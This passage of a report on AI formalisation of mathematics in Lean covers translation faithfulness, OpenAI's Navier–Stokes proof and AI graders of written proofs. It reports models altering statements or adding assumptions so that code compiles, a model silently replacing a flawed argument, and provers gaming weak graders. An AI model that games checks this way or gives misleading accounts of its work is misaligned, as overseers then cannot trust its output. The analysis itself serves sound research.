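Zhang and colleagues tested autoformalisation on 227 statements from four university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) translated 20 whole papers on mathematical optimisation and had experts, two per paper, compare the results with the originals.

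| System | Material | Compiled | Judged faithful | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialised translation models | 227 textbook statements | 17–35% | 10–14% | Two AI models |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | Same | 24% | 20% | Two AI models |
| GPT-5.2 with search and access to Lean | Same | 87% | 58% | Two AI models |
| Aristotle (2025) | 59 of the same statements | 90% | 80% | Majority of three people |
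| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 227 textbook statements | 94% | 83% | GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | Same | 96% | 83% | GPT-5.2 |
| Paper2Lean | 494 items from 20 papers | 100% | 96% | Experts |

The rows aren't a fair ranking, because the judges and the material differ, but the gap between compiling and being faithful is still informative. A model that keeps editing a translation until the errors disappear can easily remove part of the theorem. When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages, the share of its translations that compiled rose by 49 percentage points on average, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the faithfulness test.

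Paper2Lean had a similar weakness. All 21 of its unfaithful items compiled and had complete proofs. If the system repeatedly failed to prove a statement, it could add an assumption it judged to be missing. Sometimes the paper did make that assumption elsewhere, but in other cases the system had assumed a key fact it was supposed to prove. Thirteen of the papers had no unfaithful items, while the worst had 6 out of 24.

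#### Can a model judge faithfulness?

Zhang and colleagues compared their two AI judges with three human reviewers on Aristotle's translations, and the judges agreed with the human majority in 54 of 59 cases. They rarely accepted a bad translation but rejected some good ones. This matters more as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the chance that the judge accepts an unfaithful one, and f the chance that it rejects a faithful one. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

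> e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose m and f are both 10%. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of those the judge rejects really are unfaithful. If only 1% are unfaithful, that share drops to 8%, and the judge's other rejections are mistakes.

Something like this seems to have happened with the two newest models. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations that compiled, but a second review, by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, found real errors in only 4 of them. The 83% in the table is therefore probably too low. It's hard to say by how much, because nobody rechecked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Opus reviewed some of its own translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

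### What do bad statements do to training?

Millions of translated statements will include all of these errors, but most should do little harm to a prover that trains on them. A statement that is impossible to prove, or so trivial that every attempt succeeds, wastes computing time but leaves the model unchanged. A filter like DeepSeek's removes many of these. Many other bad translations are still usable exercises, as they were for AlphaProof.

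Contradictory hypotheses are a bigger concern. A model is rewarded when it finds the contradiction, so training makes it more likely to look for contradictions first. This is a valid way to prove such theorems, but it's useless on theorems that are stated faithfully. The damage probably depends on how common the contradictory statements are. All this follows from how the reward works. The audit doesn't test it, because it measured benchmark scores, not the effects of training.

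Errors matter more when the translator is the model being trained, because its reward depends on a judgement of faithfulness. *MathForm* (2026) uses an AI judge with the same prompt to filter the training data, compute part of the reward and evaluate the result. If the judge consistently misses some kind of error, training can reward that error, and the final score won't reflect it.

### Ways to catch a wrong statement

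Human review is the obvious remedy, and it is much more practical for statements than for proofs, because a person can read a few lines about the Riemann Hypothesis but not 17 million lines of proof. Reviewers still miss things, especially default values. Three people scored the faulty matrix statement 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues' second review also found two errors, which Lean confirmed, in translations that most of the human reviewers had accepted. One translation had dropped the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement was false.

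Reviewers can also see errors that aren't there. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that a linear algebra exercise fails unless a vector space is assumed to be finite-dimensional. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the kernel of a linear map only at zero and has the same image under the map as the whole space. Such a subspace also exists in infinite dimensions, by the axiom of choice, so the Lean version is true even though it is more general than the textbook's.

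Several people can also formalise the problem independently and then prove their versions equivalent. A slip in only one version will usually make the proof fail. Gomes and Kontorovich had stated the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean before Loeffler and Stoll did, using the eta function, η(s) = (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ)ζ(s). Their version is the statement that every zero of η with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. The factor 1 − 2¹⁻ˢ is zero only when s has real part 1, so η and ζ have the same zeros in that strip. Loeffler and Stoll hadn't attempted a Lean proof that the two versions are equivalent.

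Equivalence proofs can't reveal a mistake that all the versions share, and the proofs can be hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic search on 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted. It proved 113 pairs equivalent, and the other 70 may be equivalent too. Any two statements are automatically equivalent once someone has proved both, even if one is about primes and the other about triangles, so a comparison is most informative while the problem is still open. To exclude such trivial equivalences, the search required each proof to make real use of the other statement.

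Sanity lemmas are simple facts that should hold if a definition is right. For example, Mathlib proves that ζ(0) = −1/2, ζ(2) = π²/6 and ζ(−2) = 0. These would expose many wrong definitions, but a lemma tests only the cases it covers, so all three would still hold if the default value at s = 1 were 0. The two theorems that single out the zeta function are much stronger, but they don't cover s = 1 either, so the statement has to exclude that point.

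A prover can also try to prove the negation of a statement. This would catch the midpoint problem, the faulty matrix claim and the shrunken set N, since all three are false as written. It can't catch a statement that is true but too weak, such as the one about groups of order 312. The prover can separately try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which catches statements like the one about periodic words. Either search can miss a fault, and neither would detect that a true, sensible theorem isn't the one the mathematician meant.

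In back-translation, a model turns the Lean statement into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original informal statement. This is a good way to notice a dropped hypothesis or a swapped quantifier. It can miss default values, because a model may write "a minus b" without mentioning that Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when b is larger than a. With a famous problem, the model may also write the version it remembers instead of the one in the code. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) tries to prevent the first kind of mistake in an AI judge by listing Lean's conventions, including the one for subtraction, in the prompt. The judge may still misread a definition that the list leaves out.

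## Does a Lean proof vouch for the written proof beside it?

A valid Lean proof of a faithfully formalized statement shows that the theorem is true, but not that a written proof published with it is correct, because Lean checks only the code. AI companies now often release both, and readers can easily assume that the code verifies the paper. People began to scrutinize that assumption after OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, together with a Lean version, in September 2026.

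### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and an external force f, they are

> ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f  and  ∇ · u = 0

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid. Its first two terms are the acceleration, and the next two come from friction and pressure. The second equation means the fluid keeps its volume. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, as it does for the Riemann Hypothesis.

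OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* claims to construct, for every positive viscosity, a smooth force that acts in a bounded region for a limited time. The force would drive a fluid from rest to unbounded speed at time 1, while the fluid's kinetic energy stays bounded.

The construction chooses the flow first, then sets f equal to the left-hand side of the first equation. Any flow that keeps its volume satisfies the equations this way, so the difficulty is to keep f smooth while the speed grows without limit. The flow is a spinning column that gets thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), while its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). Here h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. Kinetic energy is roughly speed squared times volume, so

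> energy ≈ τ^(−1 − 2h) × τ^(3/2 − h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)

which goes to 0 as τ does. Around the edge of the column, this flow alone would still need an infinite force. The proof adds oscillating pulses there, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents found the proof. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, the company assigned groups of agents to all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others that they can blow up. About 100 agents soon found a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

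The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on the price of OpenAI's best public model.

A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then produced and checked the Lean version in another 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, thinks this speed is the overlooked news. He uses a 2005 rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Assuming that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long, he gets 132,800 person-hours for the 166 pages. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are presumably elapsed time with many agents working.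 The comparison also assumes that Astra formalised the argument in those 166 pages, but in places it formalised a different one.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge. He alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). OpenAI denies seeing their work before they released it, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

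### Does blow-up under a force answer the prize problem?

The Clay Institute's official description asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that smooth solutions always exist in infinite space when there is no external force, and B is the same claim for a space that repeats periodically. C and D are that, in those two settings, some smooth starting flow and smooth force allow no smooth solution. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, either of which would answer the problem as worded.

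But A and C could both be true, because A is about fluids with no external force. OpenAI's proof leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without that force, which is the question many mathematicians had in mind. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out when they write the problem down, because they assumed it made no difference.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, saw that the force might be the way to solve the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had already produced blow-ups in related equations by combining infinitely many layers of flow, but the combined force wasn't smooth enough for the prize. Quanta also quotes Charles Fefferman of Princeton as "thrilled that the problem was solved". He wrote the official description, so he is probably the best authority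 on what it was meant to cover.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* is more sceptical. It takes OpenAI's plan not to claim the prize as a sign that the company doubts its result meets the formal criteria. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI states without qualification that it has resolved the problem, and the prize is worth less than the computing cost.

### How a wrong proof becomes a correct one

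*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) challenges the idea that OpenAI's Lean code verifies its manuscript. The paper begins with a much simpler theorem: if x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0. It gives a deliberately bad proof that factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are at least 0.

The factorisation is wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals −1. The second claim is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The theorem is still true, because the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square times a number that is at least 0.

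Bastounis and colleagues gave the bad proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean, with code that compiles. Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Such a proof can be very short:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
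```

The second line states the factorisation, and the tactic `ring` proves it by expanding both sides. `ring` would fail on the wrong factorisation, so a faithful translation of the bad proof can't compile. Astra succeeded only by replacing the argument. Someone who learned only that the Lean version compiled would have no reason to doubt the written proof.

A correct proof can also change in translation. Another task was to show that the diagonal entries of A² have a non-negative sum when A is a real symmetric matrix. The written proof first changes coordinates so that A is diagonal. Astra skipped this step and wrote the sum directly as a sum of squares. Both arguments are valid, but Lean checked only Astra's.

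Both examples follow from how people usually run autoformalisation. The model gets a formal statement and a written proof, drafts some Lean code, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the formal statement, so it accepts the code even if the model has repaired or replaced the written argument. If the written proof contains a real error, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

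Similarly, when a training reward is based on Lean's check, a model gets the reward for finding any valid proof. It gets no extra reward if the accompanying prose is sound or explains why the theorem is true.

### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues then asked Astra to compare parts of OpenAI's manuscript with the Lean code. Astra found two mismatches, each in about three minutes, and the researchers then worked through both in detail.

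The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions F on a flat torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The lemma gives a function φ whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F, and bounds the derivatives of φ using those of F. The manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of F to bound m derivatives of φ, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from a choice about how to add up an infinite series. One can write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has s bounded derivatives, its k-th wave has size at most about |k|^(−s). Going from F to φ can enlarge the wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives by another |k|^m. The result is

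> |k|^(−s) × |k| × |k|^m = |k|^(m + 1 − s)

With s = m + 4 this is |k|^(−3), and with s = m + 5 it is |k|^(−4). The sum over all pairs is finite in both cases. The Lean proof uses the second series, so it assumes more about F than the manuscript does.

This calculation suggests that the manuscript's bound is correct too. The difference probably doesn't affect the main theorem, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. But the Lean theorem is weaker than the lemma, so proving it doesn't verify the lemma. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in other parts of the Lean code.

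The second mismatch affects both the claim and the argument for it. Inequality (10.19) is part of a proof that two solutions to the same problem must have the same velocity. This matters because any smooth solution that lasted forever would then have to match OpenAI's, which blows up at time 1.

Let w be the difference between the two velocities and π the difference between the pressures. The inequality limits an integral that involves both of them and a cutoff function χ, which fades to 0 at a distance proportional to R:

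| Version | Upper bound on the size of ∫ π w · ∇χ |
|---|---|
| Manuscript | (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)] |

B measures the size of w near the centre, A measures how steeply w varies there, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on R. The last terms agree once the manuscript's 1/R is multiplied in, but only the Lean version contains A. The manuscript shows that B can't be large unless A is, but this doesn't limit A, so it can't turn the Lean bound into the manuscript's.

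A appears because the Lean proof uses a different argument. The manuscript cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof brings in an extra derivative of w so that it needs only an easier version of that theorem, perhaps because that version takes less work to prove in Lean.

#### What does this mean for the manuscript?

Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other paper. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply. An obvious reply would be that OpenAI promises in its repository to formalise the "results" in the manuscript, and a Lean proof of the main theorem does that even if it takes a different route from the written proof.

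Even a full list of verified lemmas wouldn't settle whether the written reasoning is sound. The Lean proof establishes that w = 0, which makes both sides of the manuscript's inequality (10.19) equal to 0, so the inequality is true. But the manuscript can't argue this way, because it needs the inequality to prove that w = 0, so its own argument for the inequality remains unchecked.

Bastounis and colleagues also say that a correct formal proof implies nothing about the correctness of the written one, which seems too strong. The Lean proof rules out the worst fault, a false conclusion. Where a Lean lemma matches a written one, it also confirms that the written lemma is true. It is unclear how much of the 166-page manuscript matches, since two examples are too few to estimate the share. OpenAI could list the Lean theorem, if any, that corresponds to each numbered result. Referees could then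 compare the statements and concentrate on results without a match and on the reasoning that connects one result to the next.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case, because it would have to resolve ambiguities that no algorithm can resolve. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation p(n, x₁, ..., x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, no number fits the definition and r doesn't exist.

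This happens with the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, which always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. A careless translation still compiles. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns a default value of 0 when the set is empty, just as 1 / 0 is 0 in Lean, so n becomes 0 and r becomes 1.

Deciding whether such an n exists is harder than the halting problem. Suppose someone had a magic box that could tell whether any ordinary program halts. For each n, the box could determine whether the equation has a solution, because a program can search for one and halt if it finds it. One could then try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until reaching an n for which the equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every n, this procedure runs forever, and the box can't detect that because a procedure that uses the box isn't an ordinary program.

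Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer use of the box would work in general when the equations have nine or more unknowns besides n. They also show that more complicated definitions of n make the question harder without limit. They summarise these results by calling faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem appears sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion. It applies to a translator that must always produce either a faithful translation or a verdict that none exists. A translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell whether n exists" isn't covered. A translator can also make the hidden assumption explicit:

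```lean
example (B : ℕ → Prop) (n : ℕ) (hn : IsLeast {j | B j} n)
    (r : ℚ) (hr : r = 1 / ((n : ℚ) + 1)) :
    (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

Here `B j` stands for "the equation has no solution when n = j", and `hn` is the assumption that n is the smallest number for which this holds. If no such number exists, the theorem applies to nothing, but a reader can see what it assumes. This adds a condition the textbook left unstated, but a careful human editor would ask for it too, and has no known method for deciding the hard cases either.

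Ordinary papers rarely raise this problem. An author who defines n as the smallest number with some property normally proves that such a number exists, and the translator can translate that proof too. Finding proofs has a similar worst-case limit, but provers have still become very useful because the problems people care about are not the worst cases.

Practical failures are better evidence that translation is difficult. Bastounis and colleagues describe a spring 2026 project in which Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon found serious errors. In one book, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, but a user reported that he couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

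Paper2Lean's translations were much more faithful. The material and judges were different, but such a large gap suggests that many errors come from weak methods rather than a limit on computation. But faithful statements don't guarantee faithful proofs. The Navier–Stokes mismatches show that a Lean proof can differ from the written one even when a strong model does the work.

### Do mathematicians learn anything from these proofs?

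Even a correct written proof may not help anyone understand the theorem. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, NPR found that few mathematicians thought the result was wrong, mostly because the Lean code had compiled. But James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the manuscript doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper", though he was also unhappy with the AI-assisted papers that he and Alpöge had rushed out.

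Many mathematicians consider this a failure at the main task. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. In a statement on 11 September, twenty-five Fields medallists, including Maynard, similarly called solving problems a proxy for understanding and warned that mass-producing "true/false" statements could harm the field.

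Terence Tao of UCLA worries about losing what people learn from the effort of solving problems. He compares AI systems that solve problems to machines that lift weights for people at the gym (Metz 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*).

Other mathematicians expect readable accounts to follow. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". An editor could build on the manuscript's physical description and outline, which fill more than 20 pages before the detailed proof. Tao's blog offers a precedent. The feed service TagTeam lists posts from July and August 2026 in which he "digests" recent counterexamples to two conjectures, one of them only partially. OpenAI has set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and communicate its results, though the group has no say over how fast the company produces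 them.

Certainty may be the main gain for people who want to use a theorem, because they can build on the result without first mastering its proof. Certainty also helps people who want to understand the proof. They needn't spend months looking for a fatal error first, and they can simplify the Lean proof one step at a time, checking that it still compiles. Bastounis and colleagues accept that knowing only whether a statement is true can be useful, since mathematicians would like to know this about the Riemann Hypothesis. But they argue that much of a proof's value would come from methods that apply elsewhere.

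Navier–Stokes is a weak example for the certainty view. In a post on Alpöge and Buckmaster's work, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao wrote that experts already widely expected blow-up under a smooth force, and that it should even be possible without one. Confirming the result therefore gave them little that they didn't already believe. They had more to learn from how the proof works, which the Lean certificate doesn't explain.

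The disagreement partly depends on how quickly people can produce good explanations. One difficult proof may keep a few experts busy for months, and a month after this manuscript came out, OpenAI released 722 others. AI systems might help with the backlog by writing better explanations, but a reward based only on Lean's verdict doesn't train them to do so. That would require a separate reward from a judge that can assess prose.

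## Is a formal target needed, or are written proofs enough?

Lean might be unnecessary for training if a model can grade proofs written in prose. Developers could have one model write the proofs and use a second model's grades as the reward. The second model is a learned grader, because it learns its standards from examples instead of following fixed rules. This approach has produced gold-medal scores in olympiad mathematics, but learned graders still accept many wrong proofs.

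### Why train on formal proofs?

Yang and colleagues argued in December 2024 that training on written mathematics would meet two obstacles beyond high-school level. First, new research problems have no worked solutions to learn from, and experts can't write enough of them by hand. Second, written proofs are hard to check. A program can't compare a proof with an answer key as it can a number, and language models are good at producing wrong steps that look right. A proof assistant helps with both problems because it checks any attempt automatically and needs no human solution. Harmonic and Axiom Math have taken a similar approach, with provers whose output Lean can check.

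When Yang and colleagues wrote their paper, models trained on written mathematics hadn't got much further than the AIME, an American high-school competition with numerical answers. Such models passed that limit within a year, but the concern about checking written proofs has held up better.

Suppose that 1 attempt in 1,000 is a correct proof, and that a grader accepts every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 1 correct proof and about 10 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted proofs are correct. In general, the share is

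> pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the chance that an attempt is correct, t is the chance that the grader accepts a correct proof, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Lean's f isn't exactly 0, given the bugs described earlier, but if it were one in a million, 99.9% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

The 9% figure is very bad for expert iteration, which would retrain the model mostly on wrong proofs. It is less bad for a policy gradient. There the expected reward is J = pt + (1 − p)f, and if t and f are constant, then

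> ∇J = (t − f)∇p

Training still pushes the model towards correct proofs, though with a weaker and noisier signal. But f isn't constant, because some kinds of wrong proof get past the grader more often than others, and training makes those kinds more common.

### Why train on written proofs?

People have written far more mathematics in prose than in Lean. By 2024, the developers of the NuminaMath model had gathered 860,000 school and competition problems with solutions, while Mathlib has only 285,000 theorems even now. Written proofs are also shorter, and they can cite results that Mathlib lacks. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues wrote in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (May 2026) that formalising a piece of research can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. That estimate already looks dated after Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, at least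 for companies that can afford billions of tokens.

Gaps in the library may also explain only part of the difficulty with advanced mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on written proofs, which need no library. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.5% on undergraduate problems and 48.9% on doctoral ones, and scores fell by an average of 17 points across all models. So at least part of the drop in Lean provers' performance at doctoral level is probably due to the mathematics itself.

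A grader can give partial credit too. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs without Lean. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model used it to grade each attempt. An attempt that gets halfway might earn 3 points instead of 0, so the model being trained can learn from a problem it has never fully solved.

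Finally, the habit of arguing carefully in words could carry over to subjects that have no proof checker.

### How does one train a grader?

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal error. A grader model learned to write a critique followed by a score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ was the grader's.

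The grader could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if the error it reported didn't exist. Experts therefore scored the critiques as well, and a second grader was trained on those scores to check whether the reported errors were real. Adding its verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second grader itself, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

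The prover then trained against the grader. It had to write a proof and an assessment of that proof, and its reward was

> R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (assessment score)

If the proof has a fatal error, the model can still score 0.24 by acknowledging the error and explaining it well, but it scores 0 if it calls the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1.

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the grader has to improve as well. Shao and colleagues generated many critiques of each new proof, kept the reported errors that further checks confirmed, and used the results as new training labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and they report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. This is a small self-improvement loop, but a mistake the graders share can pass unnoticed from round to round.

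### How can a prover fool its grader?

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a crude example. A model trained on school mathematics, with a judge of only 1.5 billion parameters and no safeguards, quickly learned to fool the judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the model's real accuracy peaked early and its answers filled up with extra brackets and HTML tags. Adding a standard penalty for drifting too far from the starting model prevented the worst of it.

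Larger graders are harder to fool. Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator read a sample of their model's proofs, and the evaluator found no clear sign of tricks aimed at the grader. The evaluator and the grader disagreed substantially on only one problem, where the proof was a long calculation with an algebraic error. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the grader in that comparison was Gemini 3 Pro, while a much smaller model supplied the rewards during training.

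Provers can exploit faults in Lean too. But patching a fault in Lean removes it permanently, while a grader that has learned to reject one bad argument may still accept a similar one.

### How often do AI graders accept wrong proofs?

Kong and colleagues tested graders on 888 AI-written proofs that experts had marked. The last two columns of this table put their error rates into the formula above:

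| Grader | Accepts correct proofs | Accepts wrong proofs | Correct among accepted, if 1 in 2 attempts is correct | The same, if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 79% | 27% | 75% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 73% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 51% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 61% | 0.2% |

Graders would probably do better than these rates in ordinary use, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs that a model had judged inconsistently across repeated checks. But a prover in training would also tend to produce proofs that are hard to judge. The graders' reasons were worse than their verdicts. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the wrong proofs but gave an adequate explanation for only 55%.

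Newer models are better at grading olympiad proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded proofs, four commercial models from 2026 scored between 81% and 85% at separating fully correct proofs from the rest, where guessing would score 50% (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, *LeanPRM*, 2026).

An automatic grader can match human marks much more closely on average than on individual proofs, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a grader's average marks for 14 models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with human marks on two sets of problems, but its developers still recommend human checks of individual results. When grades are used as a training reward, each proof has to be graded individually.

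Human graders aren't perfect either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts grading from 0 to 7 gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

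#### Does it help to grade a proof many times?

If a grader accepts 1% of wrong proofs, requiring each proof to pass two independent checks would reduce that to 0.01%. In the example with 1 correct attempt in 1,000, this would raise the share of correct proofs among those accepted from 9% to 91%. Shao and colleagues checked their most important proofs 64 times each.

Repeated checks help, but they aren't independent. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compares a grader's votes with human judgements of 600 items. When the grader found no error in any of eight votes, people still found a substantive error 7.5% of the time, compared with 30% when one vote dissented. So a single objection is a meaningful warning, but eight approvals are still far less reliable than a proof checker.

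Using different models may not solve this. The four commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested each mislabelled 20% to 28% of the 200 proofs in another benchmark. If their mistakes were independent, all four would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one proof, but they were all wrong on 26. Some of these may be errors in the benchmark's labels, but many seem likely to come from blind spots the models share.

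### Competition results

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and a model from OpenAI reached gold-medal scores with written proofs, while Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover worked in Lean. Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems, according to Shao and colleagues. DeepSeekMath-V2 later also solved five with written proofs, but solutions had been public for months by then.

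Results on the Putnam are similar. DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved 11 of the 12 problems from 2024 and scored 118 of 120 points, compared with 90 for the best human. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from 2025 in Lean.

The near tie shows that olympiad mathematics doesn't require a formal target, though it can't establish that the two methods are equally good, because these systems differ in size, training data and computing power. Discovering new proofs doesn't require a formal target either, since OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes argument in prose and another model formalised it afterwards.

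A model that writes good proofs isn't necessarily good at grading them. Barkallah and colleagues note that Deep Think graded olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy. It was probably choosing between four grades, so guessing would score about 25%, but 50% is still poor for a model with a gold-medal olympiad score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found the same gap in a small model. Training it to solve problems raised its share of correct answers from 30% to 47.5% but didn't improve its grading.

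### Combining prose and Lean

Many recent provers use both written and formal proofs. Yang and colleagues called the two approaches complementary and described an early combination of them, Draft, Sketch and Prove, which used the proof assistant Isabelle. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and AlphaProof Nexus follow the same pattern, in which a general model plans the proof and a specialised prover fills the gaps in Lean. The general model can draw on the mathematics in its training data for ideas, and Lean catches the mistakes.

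In *JURY-RL* (2026), a model answers a question several times, and a Lean pipeline tries to confirm the most common answer before the model gets its reward. This method needs no answer key, but it relies on a faithful translation of the question and answer into Lean.

Barkallah and colleagues keep the structure of a formal proof but don't use Lean. Their system turns a written proof into a series of short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and a model checks each module separately. In one olympiad proof, an earlier lemma showed that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, and the checker caught the mistake.

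They also tested the method on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. It found more of the errors than a model that read each paper as a whole. The method could be useful where Mathlib covers little of the subject, but a model still has to make every judgement, so it can't give Lean's guarantee.

### What does Lean's feedback add?

Three experiments from 2026 compare formal feedback with something else while holding much of the training constant.

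Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to train a grader of written proofs. Claude models wrote proofs in which every sentence came with a matching Lean step, without seeing whether the Lean code worked. Lean then found the first step that failed, and a second model tried to discard failures that were only about Lean's syntax. This produced 10,634 proofs with correctness labels on every step and no human scoring. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these labels, and the same model on PRM800K, an older set of human labels, with the same number of updates:

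| Benchmark | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (their own) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
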